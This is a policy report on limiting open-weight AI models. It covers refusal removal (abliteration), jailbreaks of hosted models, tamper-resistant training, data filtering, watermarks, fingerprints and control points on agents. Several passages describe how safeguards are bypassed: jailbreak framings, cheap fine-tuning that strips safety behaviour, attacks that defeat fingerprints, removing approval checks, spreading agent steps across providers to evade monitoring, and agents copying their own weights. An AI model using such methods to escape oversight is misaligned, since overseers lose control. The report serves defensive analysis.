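Removing refusals makes a model answer more requests, but it adds no knowledge. A small model that gives poor answers about virology will still give poor answers after abliteration, but it will refuse less often. About 41% of the altered models that 10a Labs counted have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small by the standards of 2026. Tech Against Terrorism's scores measure only whether a model provides what the user asks for, not whether anyone could carry it out.

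However, some open-weight models do contain dangerous knowledge. In Hadley's tests of 27 models, nine produced accurate and usable instructions on weapons. Only four of the 27 were closed, so at least five of the nine were open-weight. As open models improve, the same quick edit gives access to more of this knowledge.

Giving a model a harmful skill it lacks is a different task from removing its refusals. Someone has to collect examples that teach the skill, such as working attacks on software, and train the model on them. They also need enough expertise to tell whether the model has improved. OpenAI attempted this in its tests of gpt-oss-120b. A developer who tests only whether refusals can be removed would miss the risk that someone could teach the model new harmful skills.

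Most of the malicious software that 10a Labs describes doesn't seem to depend on new skills. Its developers took models already in circulation whose refusals had been removed, then added instructions, tools and an interface.

### Hosted models can be tricked too

Users can also get harmful answers out of hosted models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request, or a whole conversation, so that a model does something it was trained to refuse. Posing the request as a poem has sometimes worked. Hadley's tests used one plain question at a time and no jailbreaks, and about a third of the answers still gave real help with weapons or attacks. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead.

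Hosting a model doesn't make its refusal training any deeper. In the same tests, the two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. Hosted models can also be vulnerable to fine-tuning if the provider sells it as a service. In 2023, researchers removed the safety behaviour from a commercial hosted model by fine-tuning it on ten examples for a few dollars.

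A jailbreak passes through the provider's machines, where the provider may notice it, close the account and block the technique for everyone, as Anthropic did with the reported method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. A customer's fine-tuned version also stays on those machines, and the provider can delete it. An abliterated model, however, needs no clever wording, and its owner can keep using it for as long as they like.

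The provider's advantage depends on whether it pays attention. In autumn 2026, the security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi K2.6 and got it to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. According to CBS News, Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back. Even if Moonshot made a fix, it would be certain to reach only the company's own service, because Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model.

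## Training and testing models to withstand tampering

To outlast publication, a limit must be built into the weights and hard to remove. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort someone with the weights needs to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious.

Success is therefore a matter of cost. A safeguard works against a particular person if undoing it would cost them more than getting the same help some other way, for example from textbooks, a hired expert or a different model. Suppose someone could pay a chemist $20,000 for the help they want. A safeguard that costs $200 to remove makes no difference to them, while one that costs $50,000 sends them to the chemist instead. (It prevents the harm only if the chemist says no.)

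The difficulty of tampering with a model depends on the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers specify which attacker they have in mind before they test a model, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Because people share altered models, such as abliterated ones, what matters is often how difficult tampering is for the most capable person willing to share the result, rather than for the average criminal.

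### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on text about that subject. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the lists of numbers inside the model in a direction unrelated to the original one when the text is harmful, and keeps them as they were when it is harmless. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also simulates attacks by disturbing the model in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance.

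So far, none of these methods lasts long against fine-tuning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that dozens of examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes.

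People who invent defences tend to report better results than other researchers find. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often claim that their defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a step is one adjustment of the weights, usually made after a batch of examples. At 16 examples a batch, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

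Fine-tuning can remove a safeguard even when no one intends it to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. As with refusals, the likely explanation is that training added at the end suppresses knowledge but leaves most of it in place.

### Leaving the knowledge out

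A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the text before training a model on it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take much more work than uncovering knowledge it already contains. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in how the researchers had filtered their training text.

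The filter had two stages. First, a program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a long list of terms such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this word search, which takes little computing power. A small classifier then processed only the flagged documents to determine which to discard. This kept the whole process to less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the main training set, including a lot of harmless biology.

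The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. To correct for this, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version, and showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

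O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted substantially, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either. Directly altering the numbers inside the model while it answered a question was surprisingly effective, raising scores on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the harder one.

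The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the main obstacle, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble it. For comparison, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their estimate is an informed guess, since nobody has measured how much effort a genuinely dangerous dataset takes or how well a model would learn from it. If it is roughly right, filtering could stop an amateur working alone, but probably not a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and less need of the model.

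Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning bypassed the circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and having the abstract in the prompt.

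This is a serious gap because anyone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search engine could look up the information directly, so the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact in one abstract, but it is less convincing for a task that involves finding twenty papers, spotting which are wrong and explaining the rest to a beginner. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

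The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, on the theory that correcting a false belief might be harder than filling a gap in knowledge. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

These were small, text-only models without chat training, and multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. The filter also suited the test unusually well, because its keywords came from the same collection of papers that the researchers later used in the attack. A developer worried about a vaguer danger would have no such list of keywords.

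### Why filtering did so little for gpt-oss

Filtering training data had much less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

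This doesn't really contradict *Deep Ignorance*. If fifty papers describe a technique, halving the dataset leaves about twenty-five, which may be plenty to learn it from. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject and accepted the loss of harmless ones. Their comparison was also cleaner than the one between gpt-oss and o4-mini, which differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect of the filtering.

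A developer's statement that it filtered its training data means little without details and a test. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. The UK AI Security Institute still rates data curation and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Several of its researchers co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, so its endorsement of data curation is not independent.

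### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with good reasons to want it. A developer has to train two models to offer one version that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted laboratory and another that can't. Anthropic calls filtering a "blunt instrument" for this reason.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describe a way to get several versions from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds small extra modules to many layers of the model, one for each sensitive subject. With two subjects, the output of such a layer is

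core(*x*) + *m*<sub>1</sub> · module<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *m*<sub>2</sub> · module<sub>2</sub>(*x*),

where *x* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. When the text is general, training adjusts the core, sometimes with a random module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without one. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer deletes the virology module.

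In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering. GRAM provided five combinations of knowledge from one training run, whereas filtering would have needed a separate run for each.

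GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, filtering let unlabelled virology text into the general training. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module on, but the knowledge still collected mostly in the right module. The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through training. For GRAM, the figure was 60%. This could be an advantage in practice because no filter will catch everything on the internet, although mistakes in a real dataset are unlikely to be as random as the missing labels were in this test.

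The evidence on tampering is thinner. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used. GRAM withstood this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but MaxEnt was mostly reversed. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more resources could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

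They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject, and the less it recovered under attack. That is promising, but the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew, which probably explains some of the improvement. Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to someone planning an attack. Their largest model is smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and gpt-oss-120b has about 23 times as many weights as their largest model.

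A developer could delete the sensitive modules from a model, publish the remaining weights, and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers. Roland and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. They also don't know whether later chat training would blur the separation between the modules and the rest of the model, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned it as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, and the results don't support a much stronger claim.

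### Testing for the worst case

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test what the model could do without them. In this worst-case test, the developer fine-tunes the model for harm before release and measures how dangerous it becomes. The UK AI Security Institute considers this a crucial step for open-weight releases. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues, writing mostly in 2025, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one.

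Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused, with little or no loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to research questions with a web browser and to find errors that another OpenAI model had planted in laboratory protocols. They also used other biology datasets. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition exercises in which players break into a system to find hidden text.

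They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The table summarises the four main biology tests.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning |
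|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | 20% | Above experts, below o3, similar to the other open models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Reasons why unpublished protocols went wrong | Not stated | Below o3, clearly above the other open models |

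The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models at biology, though the comparison understates the other models' abilities because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune them for harm or give them the same tools. OpenAI's reassurance that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most tests applies to the released version without a browser.

Fine-tuning barely improved hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and none of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a good approach too early.

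OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below "High" relies heavily on the comparison with o3. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert score on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the conclusion depended a good deal on that ability. METR asked OpenAI to set out and justify clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't say what they were.

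METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while the figures in METR's table add up to eight. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 working days, and didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review also left out the case of a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version for others to build on. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says this didn't change its conclusions.

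The test probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their agent software simple, and that they did not try adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. An attacker also has years to work on a published model, with better tools than OpenAI had in 2025. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian parliamentarians in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

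Even so, OpenAI's test gave the company a much better basis for its decision than counting refusals would have. But such tests become less reassuring as models improve. According to Zhang, in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer testing an open-weight model of similar ability by fine-tuning it for harm might get the same inconclusive answer, and could not withdraw the model after releasing it.

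### Which limits can be built in

Keeping specialist knowledge out of a model is the most promising way to limit it durably. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this works because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. General tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, don't depend on particular facts. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better. Refusal is also a general tendency, so filtering is unlikely to make it durable.

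Hacking is harder to classify because it takes both knowledge and general skill. A programmer who knows how to find a flaw in order to fix it also knows most of what an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive knowledge. GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't settle this, because it was trained on research papers, and Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. OpenAI's results suggest a further problem, because gpt-oss was held back mostly by poor planning and poor use of tools, and developers are trying hard to improve both for every customer. A model without those skills would be safer, but it would make a poor coding assistant.

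The case for a built-in cap on autonomy is weaker still. A developer can train a model to stop and ask for approval before each risky step, but fine-tuning would presumably remove this tendency as easily as it removes refusals. Limits on tools, time and spending are mostly set in the agent software, which the person running the model chooses. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the GRAM experiments tested a built-in limit on autonomy.

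## Private use: what can be monitored and what limits an agent

If a limit isn't in the weights, someone outside the model has to enforce it, and to do that they need to know what users are doing. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can monitor an open-weight model from one central place. Several parties do hold some record of private use, but they mostly know only that someone has downloaded or is running a model, not what anyone asks it to do.

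### What each party can see

A developer can see almost nothing of how a downloaded model is used, because the files contain no program that could report back. The software that runs the model may send usage statistics to its own makers, but the user can turn that off or choose another program. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect signals, such as abuse of similar hosted models, altered versions that people publish, and warnings from others in the field. If a provider catches customers using its hosted model to write scam emails, for example, other people are probably doing the same with downloaded ones. Such signals can alert a developer to a type of misuse, but the developer still won't know who is responsible or how common it is.

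A model hub such as Hugging Face records how often people download a model and can inspect whatever they upload, which is why researchers can count abliterated models. An altered model without an honest label is harder to spot. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing how the models on such a platform descend from one another would take millions of pairwise comparisons, with potentially thousands of new uploads every day. If someone alters a model at home and never uploads it, the hub records only the original download.

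A cloud provider that rents out machines knows who pays, which machines the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It seldom looks at the content. The customer runs their own programs on the machine, and a hospital would hardly rent one if the provider read its patient notes. A machine that runs a model day and night looks much the same from outside whether it is translating contracts or writing malware. If someone complains, though, the cloud provider can switch the machine off, which neither the developer nor the hub can do. (What the law requires of it is a separate question.)

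### Who needs to rent a machine

Only people who can't run a model on their own hardware need a cloud provider, and that depends mainly on memory. The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

The 117 billion weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b take up 58.5 GB at four bits each. The published files are slightly larger because OpenAI stores some of the weights more precisely, but the model still fits on one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. At four bits per weight, a model with 1.05 trillion weights, roughly the size of Amazon's Ergo, needs 525 GB. Seven of these processors could hold it, but cloud providers usually rent out machines with eight, which have 640 GB in total.

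Rental prices vary between providers and change quickly. The table assumes $3 an hour for each processor.

| Weights | Memory at four bits | 80 GB processors | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 7 GB | None: a gaming graphics card will do | – |
| 117 billion | 58.5 GB | 1 | $3 |
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 8 (one machine) | $24 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 (three machines) | $72 |

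At that price, a machine for the 1.05-trillion-parameter model costs about $17,500 a month to run continuously. Newer processors have more memory, so a user needs fewer of them, but each one costs more to rent.

Working memory comes on top. For every token in a conversation, the software keeps lists of numbers from each layer of the model, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for the next token. Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, has 70 billion weights in 80 layers, and each layer keeps 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes each, one token takes

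80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about a third of a megabyte. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 33 GB, nearly as much as the 35 GB that the weights take up at four bits. Many newer models are more economical, but the memory still grows with the length of the text. This matters for agents because they read a lot of files and web pages, and each agent running at the same time needs working memory of its own.

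A person with a gaming computer can use a small model without any company knowing. Most people who want to use a trillion-weight model have to rent hardware, so at least one company knows they are running something large.

### Machines that strangers can find

Outsiders can sometimes find the computers on which people run open-weight models. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers from the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to look for computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 of these computers in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

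Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The researchers could find a machine only if its owner had changed a setting that opened it to the internet, so their count is a minimum, and nobody knows how many other machines run Ollama. They saw 36% of the machines they found only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

The scan is still unusually good evidence of how people run these models. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion weights, and 72% of the compressed formats used four bits, which fits the memory arithmetic. About 48% of the machines listed tool use as a capability of their models. At least 201 ran a standard "uncensored" system prompt. SentinelLABS calls that a lower bound because it could read only the prompts that were exposed.

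The researchers couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method. Even when investigators can identify a machine's owner, someone else may be using the model. Many of these machines require no password, so a stranger can send them requests while the owner pays for the electricity.

The fullest record is often on the user's own computer, which may hold old conversations, logs and the model itself. Police who seize the computer can examine these unless the user has deleted or encrypted them. But police need a reason to look, and by then the harm has often happened, so these records are more useful for solving crimes than for preventing them.

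### Watermarks in the text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in what a model writes. In the best-known scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list", which might contain half of all possible tokens. The software slightly raises the score of each green token before it picks the next one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, give or take 7. The odds of getting 140 by chance are less than one in ten million.

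This works for a hosted model because the provider runs the software that picks the tokens. Someone with the weights can simply leave that step out. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, therefore put the pattern into the weights themselves. They change the model's last layer, which gives each possible next token its score, so that the layer favours certain tokens depending on the meaning of the text so far. To test a passage of *T* tokens, the developer calculates

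(1/*T*) × the sum over all tokens of log(*p*<sub>marked</sub> / *p*<sub>original</sub>),

where the two *p*s are the probabilities that the watermarked model and the original model give to each token. A high average suggests that the watermarked model wrote the passage.

This method detected at least 99% of watermarked 200-token passages from two models with about 7 billion weights each, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written passages. When another model paraphrased the watermarked passages, detection fell to 91% for one model and 79% for the other. Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned a watermarked model to follow instructions, as many ordinary users would. They still detected all of its news-style text, but only about 70% of its answers to instructions. Three rival methods detected between 9% and 71% of the answers.

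Further fine-tuning on web text to remove the watermark weakened all four methods, though OpenStamp lasted best. Replacing the model's last layer was a poor attack because the model still predicted text far worse than before, even after 800 million tokens of training for the new layer.

Methods also differ in how well their watermarks survive changes that aren't meant to evade detection. Compressing the weights to eight or four bits made no real difference to OpenStamp. For another method, *MarkTune* (2025) reports that detection fell from 96% to 75% after compression to eight bits, and to 58% after merging (combining the weights of two models). *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a way to embed a watermark so that merging partly restores it after fine-tuning has weakened it. Progress has mostly been in making watermarks survive changes by people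 who aren't trying to remove them.

A detector that catches 70% of watermarked text can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 come from the watermarked model. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it correctly flags 7,000 posts and wrongly flags 9,900. Real posts are often shorter than 200 tokens, which makes detection harder. Bakshi and colleagues warn that their score is not a formal statistical test, because its usual value on unmarked text depends on where the text comes from. This would weaken the score as evidence in court.

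Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model. Everyone who downloads the weights gets the same pattern, so it can't show which of perhaps a million people produced a text. The developer could give each downloader a slightly different version, but once someone shared their copy, its mark would point to the original downloader rather than the person who used it.

### Fingerprints in the model

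A fingerprint is a feature that lets an investigator recognise a model and its descendants. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reserves the word for features the developer did not plant, but other researchers also use it for planted ones. A fingerprint could show, for example, that a company's supposedly original model is a fine-tuned Qwen, which might matter in a licence dispute.

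Investigators can best trace a suspect model's origin when they have its weights. *SELF* (2025) derives a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weights, and reports that a version of Llama 2 still matched the original after fine-tuning heavy enough to damage its performance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* expresses less confidence in weight-based methods in general, because long further training or removing whole parts of a model can change the weights substantially.

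More often, investigators can only send a model questions and read the answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for prompts that reliably make a model and its descendants more likely to produce one word than another. It tests this method on five base models and around 700 suspect models. Planted fingerprints have had mixed results. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two older schemes worked between 0% and 40% of the time after fine-tuning on French conversations, while the paper's own scheme worked every time.

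*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify models by the internal patterns behind their refusals. These patterns survive compression, ordinary fine-tuning and merging, but are vulnerable to attacks that break the safety training. Abliteration, which removes refusals, is such an attack, so the method is probably least reliable for abliterated models, where it would be most useful.

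Most of these tests assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the model's origin. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) assumes that someone is, and its attacks completely bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. The models in these experiments are also small. *Stemma* (2026), whose demanding test cases include merged and distilled models, uses models with at most 14 billion weights.

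The more basic problem is that a fingerprint test needs either the weights or the answers, and outsiders can get neither when a model runs on someone's own computer. Developers also seem to make little use of these tools. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most downloaded model from each of ten leading developers in 2025, and none mentioned watermarks or fingerprints as a safety measure, although some developers may use them without saying so. Bengio and colleagues still consider watermarks worthwhile for studying how AI-generated content spreads, even though people can remove them. That seems fair, because researchers can learn a lot from users who leave the watermarks in, who are presumably the majority.

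### Where each limit on an agent acts

Somebody must be able to stop misuse as well as see it. For agents, whether anyone can depends on how the agent software works. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command or open a web page, the agent software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. A limit on the agent's actions is usually a check somewhere in this loop, and whoever runs that part of the loop can remove it.

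Agents commonly run in one of three ways. The provider runs both the model and the agent software, the user runs the agent software and calls a hosted model, or the user runs both.

| Limit | Provider runs both | User's software calls a hosted model | User runs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before actions | Provider can require it | User sets it, but the provider can refuse the next step | User sets it |
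| Tool permissions | Provider chooses the tools | User chooses, but the provider sees the requests | User chooses |
| Time and spending caps | Provider can stop the run | Provider can stop answering | Only hardware and money |
| Monitoring of action sequences | Provider sees every step | Provider sees what the software sends and what the model answers | User only |
| Shutdown | Provider | Provider can cut off the model | User, or whoever controls the machine |

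Requiring human approval is the easiest limit to remove. The software pauses before a risky step, such as deleting files, and waits for a person to click. Many users find this tedious and approve everything in advance if the software lets them. The provider of a hosted model may still notice what the agent does next, but a user running a downloaded model can delete the check from the software without anyone else knowing.

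**Tool permissions** are more durable when someone other than the user controls the tool. An agent can't make a payment without access to a bank account, whatever its software allows, and the bank may ask the account holder to confirm the payment by phone. Such limits still apply after a model's weights are published because they don't depend on who runs the model. But they can still fail. SentinelLABS notes that websites tend to trust traffic from home internet connections, so an agent on a household computer can look like an ordinary visitor.

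**Time and spending caps** are simple for a provider to apply because it already counts tokens for billing. A customer can get around a cap by opening a second account, so its effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks identity. An agent on downloaded weights can run until its owner stops it or can't pay for the hardware.

**Monitoring sequences** of requests matters because single steps often look innocent. An agent might list a company's staff, register a web address that resembles the company's and write a polite email about passwords. Together, these steps look like preparation for fraud. A provider can look for such patterns across an account's requests, but an attacker can hide them by spreading the steps over several providers, or by using a hosted model for the harmless steps and a downloaded one for the rest.

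If the company hosting a model stops answering an agent's requests, the agent can't take another step with that model, but any program it has already started elsewhere keeps running. To stop an agent that uses a downloaded model, outsiders have to reach the machine running it. SentinelLABS notes that a cloud provider can disable a rented machine, cancel its credentials or cut its network connection, but that these options often don't exist for a computer in someone's home.

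Toh and Jain propose an autonomy scale whose top level includes agents that acquire resources and start other agents. A hosted agent that did this would still depend on the provider for every copy, while an agent with access to its own weights could, in principle, copy them to another machine. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They may be right about today's agents, but such evidence would be hard to collect because only the people running private agents see what those agents do.

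Private operation can also make limits stricter. A law firm that runs an open-weight agent on its own server can log every action, block internet access and stop its employees from changing the software. These limits restrict the employees as firmly as a provider's would, but the firm itself can remove them.

Casper and colleagues discuss a possible compromise, in which the user downloads most of the model but the developer keeps some layers on its own server. Generating each token would then require the server, so the developer could count tokens and cut a user off. Constant communication with the server slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing layers of small models. Nobody knows yet how hard it would be to reconstruct those of a large model. Such a model is also not open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run it independently.

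### Lifting a limit and running agents well

Anyone who can edit a settings file can let an agent work all night, but the extra time doesn't ensure good work. Poor planning limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's hacking tests, and removing a time limit would not have fixed that. Stronger open models do better, though Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed well below Claude Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private software tasks.

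Good agent software can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, but it takes skill to build. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools, and skilled developers can alter a model on a single machine. The third group is professional teams, which are generally needed to build agents and optimise whole systems. The fourth has resources comparable to those of the model's original developer. A professional team can publish its agent software, just as it can publish an altered model, so the other groups can use it too.

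Computing power is harder to share than software. Running 1,000 agents at once on the 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take 50 eight-processor machines if each machine can serve 20 agents. The machines would cost $1,200 an hour at the assumed rent, or almost $900,000 a month. A criminal gang might find the money, but a cloud provider would notice a new customer asking for 400 processors. This is one reason some proposals for controlling AI focus on computing power.

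A single agent can run on one rented processor, which costs $72 a day at the same rate and can run gpt-oss-120b. Many frauds need no more than that. Some attackers may avoid paying at all by using other people's exposed machines. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 that ran capable models and were online 87% of the time on average. Most exposed machines run fairly small models, so they are better suited to producing spam than to a long, difficult hacking campaign.

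## What licences, regulators and export controls can still reach

A law against misusing an open-weight model applies to a person running it at home as well as to a bank. But a bank has auditors, employees who may report wrongdoing and a lot of money to lose, while a person at home may leave no trace that outsiders can see.

### Who the law can reach

A rule stays binding even if nobody can detect most breaches, because courts can still punish the ones that come to light. Whether it changes what people do is a separate question. If someone cares only about money, a penalty deters them when

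probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Fines deter firms more easily than people at home. To use invented numbers, suppose a firm would save $1 million by ignoring a rule, the fine is $10 million and regulators have a 20% chance of noticing. The expected fine is $2 million, so the firm does better by complying. Someone at home might gain $500, face a $5,000 fine and have a 1% chance of being caught, which makes the expected fine only $50. The fine would have to exceed $50,000 to outweigh the gain, and even that would do little to deter someone who couldn't pay it. The table sorts users by how far the law can reach them.

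| User | How easily authorities can find them | What the law can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Easily | Fine them, order them to stop, or let others sue them |
| Public hosts and cloud providers | Easily | Order them to remove files or switch off machines |
| Small firms | Usually only after a complaint | Apply the same rules, though seldom in practice |
| Anonymous individuals | Rarely, and mostly after a crime | Prosecute them for what they did with the model |
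| Foreign states | Easily, but no court can compel them | Restrict trade, impose sanctions or negotiate |

Hosts matter even if they make little use of models themselves, because an order to one large platform affects everyone who would have downloaded from it. The order does not affect people who already have the files.

Liability law also mainly reaches commercial users. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can hold companies that deploy a modified model responsible for the damage it does. Gomes adds that liability gives commercial users a reason to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse largely unaddressed.

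Foreign states don't need published weights to obtain powerful models. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments building their own, and says the most dangerous of these might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army.

### What a licence can forbid

A licence sets out what the developer allows people to do with the weights. Some licences, such as the MIT licence for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, permit practically any use as long as the copyright notice stays with the files. Others, including those for Amazon's Ergo and Meta's Llama models, come with an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden purposes such as weapons development or fraud.

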